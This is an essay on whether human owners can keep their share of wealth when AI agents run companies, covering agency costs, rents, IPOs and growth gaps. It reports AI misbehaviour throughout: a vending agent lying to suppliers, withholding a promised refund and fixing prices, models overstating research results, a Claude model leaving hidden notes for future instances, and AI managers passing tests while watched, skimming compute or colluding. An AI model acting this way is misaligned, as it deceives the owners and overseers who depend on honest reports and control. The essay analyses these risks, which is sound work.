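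Agents soon became much better at making money. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported on a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending business for a year. It was told to do whatever it took to end with the largest bank balance, and it turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, well above the previous record. It also promised a customer a refund and then chose not to send it, lied to suppliers about what their competitors charged, and, in a version with several competing agents, arranged to fix prices. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would not have noticed any of this. The model seems to have realised that it was in a simulation, so it might have acted differently with real customers.

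In a talk to AI researchers, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) explains why owners might come to judge AI managers by results alone. The less people understand a business, the more sense it makes to let an AI act and then reward it if they like what they measure. An AI trained this way learns to produce good measurements. It might do so by running the business well, flattering the people who judge it, or changing the records they look at. If people catch and penalise bad behaviour, the AI might learn to behave, or it might learn which kinds they can catch. Christiano didn't know which was more likely.

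*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, bears on how far owners can trust an agent's reports about its own work. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups made their results sound better than they were.

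Overstatement doesn't prove bad intent, and human researchers and chief executives overstate their results too. Epoch could detect the overstatement because it knew how well the human method worked and could test what the models had produced. The owner of an AI-run company in a new industry may have no such comparison, and most of what she knows about the company will come from the managers she is trying to judge.

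### Hiring aligned AIs to watch the managers

The best reply to Millidge comes from his reader, who argues that owners could have equally capable, aligned AIs of their own and would then know as much as their rivals. An owner could use some of them as managers and others as auditors and lawyers. Her auditor could read the billion pages overnight, and her lawyer could spot the twenty-year contract before the company signed it. Delaware law currently requires directors to be natural persons, so she couldn't make an AI a director, but a human director could take its advice, and legislators could change the rule.

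This could even reverse part of what Berle and Means described. Small shareholders stay ignorant because learning about a company costs more than they could gain from it. Suppose better directors would raise a company's value by 1 percent. A woman with $10,000 of its shares would gain $100, but if her votes have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, they are worth a hundredth of a cent to her. Even a very cheap AI adviser costs more than that. But advisers working for ten million such shareholders could agree on a candidate and vote together, which the shareholders could never organise by themselves. Large investors have already started to use AI for advice on votes. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management arm replaced outside firms' advice on American shareholder votes with its own AI system.

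Control depends on whether decisions follow what humans want, so the owner wouldn't have to understand her advisers' advice to keep her share of it. She could keep her share without ever reading a report if her advisers really tried to find out what she wants and voted accordingly. Christiano makes a similar point about AI in general. He already trusts other people to run warehouses that he doesn't understand, and he sees nothing inherently bad in only AIs understanding some things, provided they are trustworthy. Even in his optimistic scenarios, AIs do most of the monitoring of other AIs, including most law enforcement, and could take over if they all wanted to.

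The reply therefore works if the advisers are aligned. This makes premise 3 depend more on alignment than on company law, because even today's weakened shareholder rights might be enough with aligned advisers, while much stronger rights might not be enough without them. Holders of non-voting shares are an exception, since even an excellent adviser can't give them a vote.

Alignment is also not enough if owners can't tell which AIs are aligned. Every adviser will say that it is, and a capable misaligned one can pass a test by behaving well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Suppose that out of 100 advisers, 90 are aligned and all pass a test, but 8 of the 10 misaligned ones pass too. An owner who hires one of the 98 that passed has raised her chance of getting an aligned adviser only from 90 percent to about 92. Repeating the test doesn't help if the same eight misaligned advisers pass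 every time.

A shareholder can't rely on good results to show that an AI adviser is aligned, because a misaligned adviser as capable as the others could serve her well until it had something to gain from stopping. Asking a second AI about the first doesn't help much unless she has some reason to trust the second.

Some work is easier to check than to do. An auditor needs to find only one false invoice to expose a fraud, and a simple program can verify a mathematical proof that took great ingenuity to find. Where managers' work is this easy to check, an older and weaker AI that people understand well could watch a newer one. But much of what a company's managers decide is harder to check. No procedure can confirm that a merger serves what the shareholders will want in twenty years, and a manager with its own aims has the most room to pursue them in decisions like these.

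Owners can also hire several advisers and compare their answers, but this helps only if the advisers fail independently. Suppose each of three auditors has a 20 percent chance of missing a problem. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8 percent if their failures are independent, but still 20 percent if they are copies of one model and fail in the same way. Anthropic's shop is a small example of the second case. In the second half of 2025, the company added an AI chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper and make it more disciplined, but both ran on Claude. The chief executive was supposed to correct the shopkeeper's leniency toward customers, yet it granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

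Advisers from rival developers should share fewer flaws than advisers from the same developer, but they may still share some because they are trained on much of the same text with similar methods. If one company's model has learned to please its examiners, the other companies' models may have too. If there is a 10 percent chance that all the advisers share a flaw that hides the problem, adding more of them cannot bring the chance of missing it below 10 percent.

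## How much AI managers could keep for themselves

Managers whom nobody can check well may also keep some of the profits, even if they otherwise run the company exactly as its shareholders wish. This matters to the fixed-share argument because people no longer control whatever AI managers keep and invest for their own ends.

### The parts of an agency cost

In economics, agency cost is what an owner loses by having someone else manage her property. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divided it into three parts: what the owner spends on monitoring the manager, what the manager spends on guarantees of good behaviour, and the residual loss the owner still bears because the manager's decisions aren't the best ones for her.

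Suppose a company would earn $100 million a year if its manager did exactly what the owners wanted. The owners spend $2 million on auditors, and the manager spends $1 million on insurance that would compensate them if he stole. He still spends $4 million of the company's money on a private jet and a house by the sea. He also passes up a new product that would have earned $3 million, because he doesn't want to learn the technology. The agency cost is the total of these amounts, $10 million. The agency rent is the part the manager gains, which is the $4 million for the jet and the house.

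Leakage is the fraction of new value created with human-owned capital that ends up as AI-controlled wealth. If the manager were an AI that used the $4 million for its own ends, leakage would be about 4 percent. The owners would also lose the other $6 million, but the AI would not gain it.

Jensen and Meckling explain a manager's extravagance by how much of the cost she bears. A founder who owns all the stock bears the full cost of thicker carpets. If she sells 5 percent of the stock, she bears 95 cents of each dollar spent on them. A hired manager with a thousandth of the stock bears a tenth of a cent, and an AI that owns no stock bears nothing.

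Investors who expect a company's managers to enrich themselves pay less for its shares, so the loss falls on the founder who sold them. A passive owner who buys at the lower price can therefore still earn a normal return. The discount doesn't protect humans as a group, though, because the founder who bears the loss is also human.

### Why competition leaves managers a rent

A manager who knows something the owner can't observe can also earn a rent openly, as pay. *Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents* (Biais and Landier, 2018) shows why rival managers offering to work for less can fail to bid this rent away, even when managers are plentiful and the owner has all the bargaining power.

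Suppose a project returns $10 million if the manager works hard. If he slacks, it has a 20 percent chance of returning nothing, and slacking is worth $200,000 to him. The owner sees only the result, and the worst she can do after a failure is pay him nothing. If she promises him $500,000 for success, he gets $500,000 by working, but slacking is worth $600,000 to him: $400,000 in expected pay plus the $200,000. He will work only if she promises at least $1 million, even if he would have taken the job for far less.

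A hundred unemployed managers might offer to do the job for $500,000. The owner would turn them all down because she would know each would slack. She keeps $9 million if she pays the full $1 million, but only $7.6 million on average with a cheaper manager who slacks.

The rent would disappear if managers could buy the job in advance or pay for their failures. An AI that owns nothing can do neither, but Assadi proposes giving AIs property, which they could then lose.

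Competition can still shrink the rent by helping owners find managers who are less tempted to slack. If slacking is worth only $100,000 to one candidate, a promise of $500,000 is enough to make him work. But in Biais and Landier's model, even a very small cost of searching for another manager weakens competition between managers of the same generation.

Owners can also save money by paying later. If a patient manager stays for two years, a single promise of $1 million at the end can keep him working through both years. This works badly for managers close to retirement, and an AI model that expects to be replaced within months is in a similar position. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) suggests giving personal AI agents a longer horizon by letting their memory and reputation carry over from week to week.

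Complex work increases the rent, because a manager with more things to check gains more by not checking them. In the model, each generation of managers can learn slightly more complex methods than the last and still find work, so rents keep rising. Eventually the owners earn less even though the projects return more. Biais and Landier found that pay at American companies between 2010 and 2016 grew more in industries where complexity had increased more, although they don't claim that complexity caused the rise. They also cite research that found that rents in finance grew without any growth in talent.

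How large a manager's take looks depends on whether it is measured against assets or returns. A fund that charges 1 percent of its investors' assets each year takes a fifth of their return if the investments earn 5 percent, but a thirtieth if they earn 30 percent. Today these fees, like executives' pay, go to other people, so they don't reduce the human share of wealth.

An aligned AI manager wouldn't need a rent, because it would work hard without a bonus. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that most people dislike work, but that developers could, in principle, design AI agents with no wish to shirk. But an owner may find such a manager no easier to recognise than an aligned adviser.

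### Whether smarter managers take more

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano warned that humans might gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue measurable goals, and that some systems might come to seek influence for its own sake.

Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this was an agency problem, and that economists had studied such problems at length without finding that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, yet the agents' rents in them are usually modest. He thought it plausible that rents grow in proportion to the activity, so that agents gain twice as much when people get twice as much value from them.

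Hanson gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage the kingdom. He doubted that the child would be worse off with more capable managers. Christiano answered that the child is worse off when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to leave more and more decisions to their own advisers, until the competition between the kingdoms is too complicated for the child to follow.

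Christiano also pointed out that the standard models assume both the owner and the agent are perfectly rational. He thought that an owner much less intelligent than her agent would face similar costs to one with less information. Hanson replied that a few models do have a less rational owner and that these don't produce huge extra rents.

Their main disagreement was over what counts as a loss. Christiano didn't expect rents to make people poorer in absolute terms unless there was a conflict. He compared the situation to China's rise, which makes Americans richer but leaves them with a smaller share of the world's influence. He was concerned about how large a share of influence over the future humans would keep.

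Hanson's proportional rule therefore allows people's incomes to grow but does not protect a fixed share. If the company in the earlier example grew a hundredfold and its AI manager still took 4 percent, the manager would get $400 million a year instead of $4 million. The owners would be far richer, but the AI could save and invest its part. Hanson accepted that paid AIs might save until together they controlled most capital. He regarded this as an old and separate worry, but it is the one that matters most for the fourth premise.

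### What the literature covers

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed the economic research to see whether it supported either side. They looked especially for models in which the principal, who delegates the work, is less rational than the agent. They found two, after what they describe as an extensive search that included conversations with several contract theorists. They found no work on how much rent AI agents could extract.

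They concluded that the research is consistent with AIs earning some rent but can't establish how much. The amount depends on the task, the agent's private information, the quality of monitoring and the amount of competition, and small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its conclusions. The models also measure only what an agent gains from the job, not what it does with those gains. For example, if a gardener saved his wages, bought a gun and shot his employer, the models wouldn't count the murder as an agency cost.

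Most of the models assume that the owner knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that this assumption could easily fail. An owner might reward an AI for reducing carbon dioxide, thinking only of ways to store it, when the AI knows of a chemical reaction that would reduce it but kill everyone. He said nobody should read the literature as showing that such things can't happen.

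Many of the models also assume that courts can enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson thought that people would stop using AIs if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. A reader objected that people might keep using them if the losses were small compared with the benefits. That seems right, and it fits the case where AI managers keep a little for themselves at a time.

Hanson protested that he had never called the literature strong evidence against high rents, and had said only that people who think AI is radically different should have to argue for it. He added that critics can complain about sensitive assumptions in any branch of economics. This is a fair defence of economic theory in general, but a handful of models with a less rational owner provide little evidence about the case in dispute. The finding that such models are rare is also hard to check because, as a forum moderator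 noted, Carlier and Davidson didn't describe their search.

In more recent models of contracts with AI agents, the agent is mostly, in effect, the company that supplies the AI, so its rent goes to human shareholders and isn't leakage. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent chooses which language model to use and how much computation to spend, and the customer pays a fraction of what the result is worth. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) lets the customer pay to inspect the work. If inspection is cheap and reveals which model the agent used, the customer needs to pay little more than the cost of the work, and the agent's rent falls towards zero. In one experiment, though, inspection raised the agent's rent, because the most capable and expensive model was worth hiring only with inspection.

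Researchers disagree about whether paying the AI itself would achieve anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that AI agents have no interests of their own, so incentive pay can't influence them. They still make decisions their owners would reject, for instance because they rely on a seller's web page that the owner never saw. An owner of such an agent would suffer a residual loss but pay no rent. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) recommends treating AI agents as rational players and paying them for performance, arguing that they will fit that description better as they improve. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes measuring how much an agent's behaviour changes with its reward, which seems the sensible way to settle the question for any particular model.

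The gap that Carlier and Davidson found seems to remain. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), for example, the principal knows how the world works and it is the agent who is mistaken.

### What an AI could keep

An AI manager can keep resources for itself even if it has no bank account in which to save a salary. Carlier and Davidson suggest treating computing power as its wage, since an AI needs it to run and could use any surplus for its own purposes. Jensen and Meckling had already included "a larger than optimal computer to play with" in their 1976 list of executives' perks. An AI that manages a data centre might record 3 percent of the chips' time as testing and use it to run copies of itself. It might also persuade the board to retain profits instead of paying dividends, and then spend them on projects it prefers.

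In each case AI-controlled wealth grows even though humans keep the legal title. Unlike a jet, which wears out, computing power can be used to earn more computing power, so even a small yearly rent could eventually matter a great deal.

If operators switch an AI off after each task, it might have no way to save anything. But some AIs may find a way to pass things on. Hadfield and Koh report that a Claude model in safety tests tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself when it expected to lose its memory.

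*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies a rent that AI takes by making extra copies of itself. Firms in the model use machines whose software decides how much output goes into new machines and how much into consumer goods. Each new machine runs a copy of the software in the machine that built it. The efficient machine builds one replacement for itself and then produces consumer goods. People control the electricity the machines run on. If buyers understand the software perfectly, machines that make too many copies can sell for nothing, so firms give them less electricity and they die out.

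The result changes if buyers can only estimate how many copies a machine has made. Suppose the estimates can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points either way, with larger errors steadily less likely. Inspectors scrap the copies whenever an estimate is too high to have come from an efficient machine. A machine that makes 5 percent too many copies loses its copies one time in eight, so its line shrinks. One that makes 1 percent too many loses its copies one time in 200, so its line grows by about half a percent per generation and doubles in about 140 generations.

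Ely and Szentes prove that some slightly greedy machine can spread in this way unless the estimates are perfect. In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

The proof relies on buyers judging each machine by a single imprecise number. Real inspectors could check that a new machine runs exactly the same code as an approved one, even if they didn't understand the code. They could also average the estimates for thousands of identical machines, which would expose an excess of 1 percent. Both checks would be less useful if AIs wrote new software for every generation. The model also doesn't show how long the takeover would take, and people might notice the shortage of consumer goods well before it was complete.

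### Competition, collusion and shared models

AI managers could face stronger competition than human ones because, as Carlier and Davidson note, copying an AI is much easier than passing one person's skills to another. An owner could hold an auction and hire whichever AI needed the smallest rent. But copies of the same model would all face the same temptations, so the auction can lower the rent only if the bidders include models that differ in how much they would take.

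Hanson's list of things that make agency problems worse includes agents being unique and agents coordinating easily. AI managers that are copies of one another are not unique, which helps owners, but they would probably find it easy to coordinate against them.

Simple pricing programs already collude without being told to. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence of the same effect at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the programs don't experiment enough to discover that undercutting competitors would raise their profits. Hadfield and Koh also warn that a developer could sell competing companies agents that keep prices high when they deal with each other.

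Coordinating on high prices benefits companies' owners at their customers' expense. AI managers could coordinate against the owners in the same way, by all keeping a similar fraction of the profits. They might not need to exchange messages. Hadfield and Koh cite work showing that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a game they play only once, where ordinary self-interested players would betray each other. For example, a program can check whether the other program's code is identical to its own and cooperate only if it is.

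Collusion would also make rents harder to see. By comparing results, owners can spot and replace a manager that keeps 10 percent of the profits while its rivals keep 4 percent. But if every manager keeps 10 percent, the loss looks like an ordinary cost of doing business.

The amount colluding managers could take would then depend on how much an owner could earn without them. In Biais and Landier's model, the owner's ability to invest her money herself limits the managers' rent. If AI-run companies could earn her 30 percent a year and she could earn only 2 percent by herself, the managers could keep almost 28 percentage points before she would do better by dismissing them. If an older AI that she trusted could earn her 25 percent, they could keep only 5 points.

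## Whether existing owners can buy into new kinds of capital

Even if AI managers kept nothing for themselves, owners could fall behind by holding assets that grow more slowly than the rest of the economy. A British family with ten thousand acres of good farmland in 1800 could have hired honest stewards, kept every acre, and still ended up with a much smaller share of the country's wealth a century later, because most of the growth was in factories, railways and towns. The fourth premise of the fixed-share argument, that human wealth grows as fast as all other wealth, therefore requires owners to keep buying into the kinds of capital that are growing.

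### What happened to the landed aristocrats

Beren Millidge doubts that existing owners can buy into new kinds of capital, because landed aristocrats failed to. The aristocrats had the money for the factories, canals and railways that industry needed, yet industrialists who started with far less overtook them. Many industrialists began with a small loan, bought one mill or mine, and used its profits to buy the next. They seldom needed a landowner's money, so landowners had little chance to buy in.

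Landowners did own the sites, but Millidge argues that they couldn't charge what the sites were worth because they didn't understand manufacturing. A landlord knew what a field yielded, and any competent farmer would get about the same from it, so he could set a rent that took nearly everything beyond what the farmer needed to live on. He knew much less about cotton mills. Suppose three mill owners want plots on his river, and a plot is worth £100 a year to one, £300 to another and £500 to the third. If he can't tell them apart and has to charge them all the same rent, his best choice is £300. Two of them pay, so he collects £600 and one plot stays empty. The owner of the most profitable mill keeps £200. If the landlord had understood each business, he could have collected £900. A competing landlord across the river would push the rent lower still.

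Owners in an AI economy would be in a similar position if only the AIs understood what a new business could earn. Millidge adds that industrialists got better terms because they were scarce and landlords were plentiful, much as investors now compete for a few promising founders. This part of the comparison seems weaker, because anyone with access to a capable AI can run another copy of it, whereas a human industrialist's skill took years to acquire.

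### How much the landowners lost, and why

Farmland made up nearly two-thirds of Britain's capital in the early eighteenth century, according to Thomas Piketty's estimates, and makes up less than 2 percent today. Its share fell mostly because other kinds of capital grew, such as houses, factories and company shares. Landed families also owned town property and government bonds, so farmland is an imperfect measure of their wealth, but their share of the very rich fell too. Landowners made up most of Britain's millionaires until about 1880, but only about a third of those who died between then and the First World War.

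The landowners' losses had several causes, which the dates help to separate. From the late 1870s, cheap American grain pushed down English farm rents by roughly a quarter over two decades, and land prices fell further. The fall in rents hurt owners more because many estates owed fixed yearly sums to lenders, widows and younger children. If an estate collected £10,000 in rent and owed £5,000 a year, a one-quarter fall in rents halved what the owner had left.

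Heavy death duties came later. The estate duty of 1894 took at most 8 percent of an estate. For a family that inherits every thirty years, that is about 0.3 percent of its wealth a year. The top rate reached 40 percent in 1919, or about 1.7 percent a year, and 80 percent in 1949, or more than 5 percent a year. Families could avoid some of the tax by giving property to their heirs early. Death duties can therefore explain much of the decline after the First World War but very little of the earlier decline.

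Many landowners also weren't free to diversify. Family settlements typically gave each heir the income from the estate for life but kept the land intact for the next generation, which stopped wasteful heirs from gambling it away. Parliament didn't give these heirs a general power to sell until 1882, after land values had begun to fall.

Trammell and Patel expect rich families to rely more on trusts that stop heirs from spending their inheritance quickly. Under full automation, a family that spent its fortune could never earn another. Such a trust would help a family keep its share of wealth, but if it also fixed which assets the family held, it could repeat the landowners' mistake.

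Some landowners profited from industry. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and the Grosvenor family's fields west of London became Mayfair and Belgravia. The rich as a group didn't lose ground, but many of them were new owners of capital. On the eve of the First World War, the richest 1 percent of Britons held around 70 percent of the country's wealth, probably a larger share than a century earlier.

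The new owners were human industrialists, so the human share of wealth stayed at 100 percent. Millidge's comparison is a reason to worry about the human share only if AIs come to own and keep wealth, as the industrialists did, rather than being property, as the steam engines were.

### Heirs who stayed rich

A reader of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average and can live in leisure, which most people can't. Another reader replied that this is true only of the few families that people still count as noble, and not of the much larger class that lived on land rents in the eighteenth century, whose descendants mostly don't live that way.

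Research on family wealth partly supports the first reader. Economic historians Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed rare surnames through English probate records from 1858 to 2012 and estimated that families kept 70 to 75 percent of their advantage from one generation to the next, measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a group of families with 100 times the average wealth would still have two or three times the average after five generations. The advantage would last a long time, but the group's wealth relative to the average would fall by about 97 percent.

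Some of the persistence probably comes from schooling, connections and inherited ability, which help heirs earn their own money. Trammell and Patel expect these advantages to fade once work no longer pays, so that heirs' wealth will depend only on how much their parents have and how much they pass on.

In any case, the objection is about the heirs' standard of living, which can rise while their share of the country's wealth falls. Suppose a family's wealth grew by 1 percent a year after inflation for 150 years while the country's grew by 2 percent. The family would end up more than four times as rich as its ancestors, but its share of the country's wealth would have fallen by more than three quarters.

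### What an index fund leaves out

A modern investor can try to avoid the landowners' mistake by buying a little of everything through an index fund, so she doesn't have to guess which companies will grow. Millidge replies that these funds mainly hold today's large companies, while most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new companies.

In ordinary times too, according to Trammell and Patel, a significant part of each year's growth comes from small young firms that expand very fast, largely by taking market share from established ones. Most of these firms are still private at that stage, so their growth enriches only their founders, early employees and private investors.

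Suppose a country's listed companies are worth $90 trillion and its young private companies $10 trillion. Ten years later, the listed companies are worth $120 trillion and the young ones $80 trillion. A pension fund that held 1 percent of every listed company has grown from $0.9 trillion to $1.2 trillion, but its share of the combined value has fallen from 0.9 percent to 0.6 percent. If the young companies then go public, the fund can buy their shares, but only at the new price.

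According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. An investor who held a fixed fraction of all listed companies since then would have seen her share of corporate capital fall by about 12 percent, or half a percent a year. Her actual loss may be smaller, because when private investors buy out a listed company, they pay its shareholders, who can reinvest the money.

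The shift seems to have happened mainly because more of a company's value now lies in its technology and less in its equipment. Outsiders can judge the value of a warehouse but not of an unfinished invention, and a company that published enough detail to convince them might let competitors copy it. Small investors who can't investigate offer less for the shares than large ones who can, so the company stays private.

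Trammell and Patel expect the trend of companies staying private to continue. Extreme inequality could even strengthen it, because companies go public to raise money from more people, and they would have little reason to do so if a few people had nearly all the money. But AI could weaken the trend by making inventions easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool.

Index investors indirectly own parts of some private companies. Amazon and Google held stakes in Anthropic, for example, so anyone with a broad index fund owned a little of it before its shares were on the market.

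### The stock-market listings of 2026

In 2026, small investors gained a more direct way to buy into AI companies. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, raised $75 billion in June by selling shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its own listing in November, and investors had asked for six or seven times as many shares as it was selling (Lim, 2026, *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors*).

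Large technology companies usually reserve 5 to 10 percent of an initial public offering for individuals, according to Randall (2026), in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*. SpaceX reserved 30 percent, but individuals sought more than $100 billion of shares, and many got fewer than they wanted. Anthropic reserved up to 20 percent, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

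Anthropic sold only a small part of itself, so individuals' share of the offering gave them little of the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, which means the shares on offer were a little over 5 percent of the company. If individuals received a fifth of those shares, they got about 1 percent of Anthropic. They have since been able to buy more on the market, but the shares give them almost no say in who runs the company.

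Much of the growth had also happened before the public could buy shares. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, while the public paid $83. For shares bought at $83 to rise by the same multiple, Anthropic would have to be worth more than $40 trillion. The venture capital firm Sound Ventures had invested $435 million, and its stake was worth about $7 billion.

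People who bought on the market fared worse. The first trade was at $111.50, and within a week the price had dropped below $83. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reports that it then reached a new high of $123.20. Of the 15 largest American listings since 2006, 11 were trading below their offer price a year after listing. An investor who can finally buy a fast-growing company may pay so much for it that her own wealth grows slowly.

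Private investors didn't all do well either, so being rich enough to invest privately is evidently not enough to hold a fixed share of what grows. Terrats, whose company sells software to venture capital funds, names only four firms with Anthropic stakes worth more than ten times what they paid, and he thinks many others may fail because they missed the AI boom. Funds of $500 million or more made up 6 percent of the American venture funds that finished raising money in the first three quarters of 2026, but they raised 78 percent of the total.

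An index's rules determine how soon the funds that track it buy a new company. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that companies once waited months to join that index but can now join after 15 trading days. Anthropic joins on December 21, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares.

The S&P 500 is slower to add new companies. In June, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) decided against relaxing its entry rules for very large ones. One rule requires a company to have made a profit over the past year and in its latest quarter (Bloomberg, *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years*, 2026). According to Randall, Anthropic made a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of an accounting change in the value of its convertible notes. Savers whose funds track the S&P 500 may therefore have to wait some time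 before those funds hold Anthropic shares.

Still, the listings are evidence that existing owners can buy in. A mill owner could expand out of profits, but a railway company had to sell shares to the public, and any landowner could buy them. Leading AI companies are more like the railways. Randall reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion on computing and infrastructure, against revenue of $33.2 billion in nine months. As long as AI companies need that much money, people who already have money can buy shares in them.

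Existing owners may not earn much by buying into new kinds of capital. British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. Trammell and Patel also note that most of the gains from railways went to the people who used them to buy and sell goods, not to the owners. Millidge's concern would apply again if AI-run companies later became cheap to start, as mills once were, and could grow without outside investors.

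The listings also decide only which humans own AI companies, so they don't change the human share of wealth.

### When the founders are AIs

New fortunes have so far kept old ones from accumulating all the wealth. When a founder with no inheritance builds a giant company, part of the economy's growth goes to her instead of the heirs of earlier founders. Trammell and Patel argue that this will stop under full automation, because the entrepreneurs will themselves be capital that people own and pass down. If an AI system starts a company to fill a gap in the market, the system's owner gets the gain that a human founder would have kept.

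This reverses Millidge's comparison, because the landowners would own the industrialists. Inequality among humans might become extreme, but humans as a group would lose nothing to the new companies.

*Dos Capital* objects that Trammell and Patel implicitly assume that humans remain the main holders of capital. It argues that if the law allowed AIs to own capital, the best returns would go to AIs that somebody had directly or indirectly instructed to seek them, and AIs would eventually control all capital. The two sides are partly describing different systems. An aligned AI founder would hand over the gain, as Trammell and Patel expect, but an AI with its own goals and bank account would keep it, as the industrialists did.

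Even an AI that isn't allowed to own anything might keep some of the gain. This is easier when it founds a company than when it manages an established one, because a new company has no past results, and perhaps no competitors, to compare it with. Suppose an AI has built a business that will be worth $50 million, and tells the owner that $10 million is a good price. If the buyer is a company run by another AI with the same goals, $40 million has come under AI control, though humans still own both companies on paper. The owner may be happy with the price, but she has made the same mistake as the river landlord.

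Trammell and Patel advise people who want to keep up with the richest to invest in private AI firms, or start them, and to take unusually large risks. They warn that most people who do this will probably go bust. Their advice is for overtaking other humans, but to protect the human share, humans together would have to own whatever the AIs create, including companies that no human has heard of.

### Land and natural resources

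Owners of natural resources don't have to watch for new kinds of capital in the same way, because nobody can make more of what they own. Trammell and Patel put the resource share of the world's income at about 5 percent, which is much less than in the distant past and shows few signs of recovering. The share is higher if it includes urban land, but much of that land is valuable because it is close to other people, which may matter less for machines. Trammell and Patel presume that the resource share would approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world, but they think it may stay low for a long time before that.

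Landowners could receive most of the income from automated production because machines can build more machines but not more land. Suppose a robot factory produces $100 million of goods a year and costs $20 million a year to build and maintain. While suitable land is plentiful, it is cheap, and anyone can build another factory. Once every suitable plot is occupied, factory owners have to bid against each other for sites, and each can pay up to $80 million a year. If better technology cut the factory's cost to $1 million a year, up to 99 percent of the income would go to the landowner.

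An owner of land can benefit from a new industry without understanding it. British landowners received a payment for every ton of coal that others dug from under their estates, and many of them knew nothing about mining. The payments lasted until the government bought out their rights under a 1938 law.

Humans might lose most of their other capital and still recover a large share of income later if they kept the land. Until then, perhaps for a long time, they would have only about 5 percent of income and would have to turn down every offer for it. AIs that could forecast scarcity better than humans would know when land was underpriced, and a landowner might sell for ten times what her field had ever been worth. A land tax could also take most of the gain.

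Land that might suit solar panels or factories is currently cheap. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But people in resource-rich countries don't necessarily own those resources. For example, foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources.

Even owning the whole planet would not secure a fixed share if the economy kept growing beyond it. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Nobody owns the rest, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars governments from claiming territory in space. Existing owners therefore have no one to buy it from, and most of the solar system's energy may go to whoever builds the first machines to collect it.

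## Whether AI-controlled wealth would compound faster

The fourth premise of the fixed-share argument, that human wealth grows as fast as all other wealth, can fail by a margin that nobody would notice in a single year. To see how much a small margin matters, divide the world's wealth into AI-controlled wealth and human wealth, which still serves its human owners. The growth gap is the yearly growth rate of AI-controlled wealth minus that of human wealth, after spending, taxes and leakage. If the gap stays the same for t years, then

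human wealth ÷ AI-controlled wealth = starting ratio × exp(−gap × t)

If humans start with 99 units of capital and AIs with 1, the two holdings become equal when the gap between their annual growth rates, multiplied by the number of years, reaches about 4.6.

| Growth gap, in points a year | Years until the holdings are equal |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,600 |
| 1 | 460 |
| 5 | 92 |
| 20 | 23 |
| 50 | 9 |

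The decline starts slowly, so people could easily mistake the early decades for stability. With a gap of 5 points, humans still have 91 percent after 46 years, but 50 percent after 92 years and 9 percent after 138. They might not feel any poorer later either, since human wealth could be growing by 25 percent a year while AI-controlled wealth grew by 30 percent.

As long as the law bars AIs from owning anything, the human share of control would fall in this way, but the human share of wealth would not. If AIs could own what they control, both would fall.

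### Who saves more

Christiano listed saving among the ways his strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He imagined that humans hold 99 percent of resources but devote only a tenth of them to influencing the future, while an AI with 1 percent devotes everything. Humans then use 9.9 percent of all resources for influence and the AI uses 1 percent, so the AI ends up with roughly 10 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent.

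He called this a one-time advantage. That would be true if people put a tenth of their wealth into a fund and reinvested all its earnings, because the fund would then grow as fast as the AI's wealth, however they spent the rest. But if people spend a tenth of their investment income every year, the AI's wealth grows faster than theirs. At a return of 5 percent, its growth rate is half a percentage point higher, and the AI needs about 900 years to catch up. At a return of 30 percent, the difference is 3 points, and the AI needs about 150 years.

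One reader thought Christiano was too relaxed even about a one-time loss, because people might decide on reflection that the future deserved much more weight, and by then they could have lost a good part of it.

Not everyone would have to pay into the fund. Suppose the owners of a tenth of human wealth save at the same rate as the AIs and earn the same return, while everyone else gradually spends everything. The savers' 9.9 units grow as fast as the AIs' 1 unit, so the human share settles at about 91 percent. If the savers start with only a hundredth of human wealth, it settles at about half. A few very thrifty people could therefore preserve much of the human share, though they would end up owning nearly all of it. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to concentrate among people in this way once almost all income comes from investments, because those who persistently save more will keep getting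 richer relative to everyone else.

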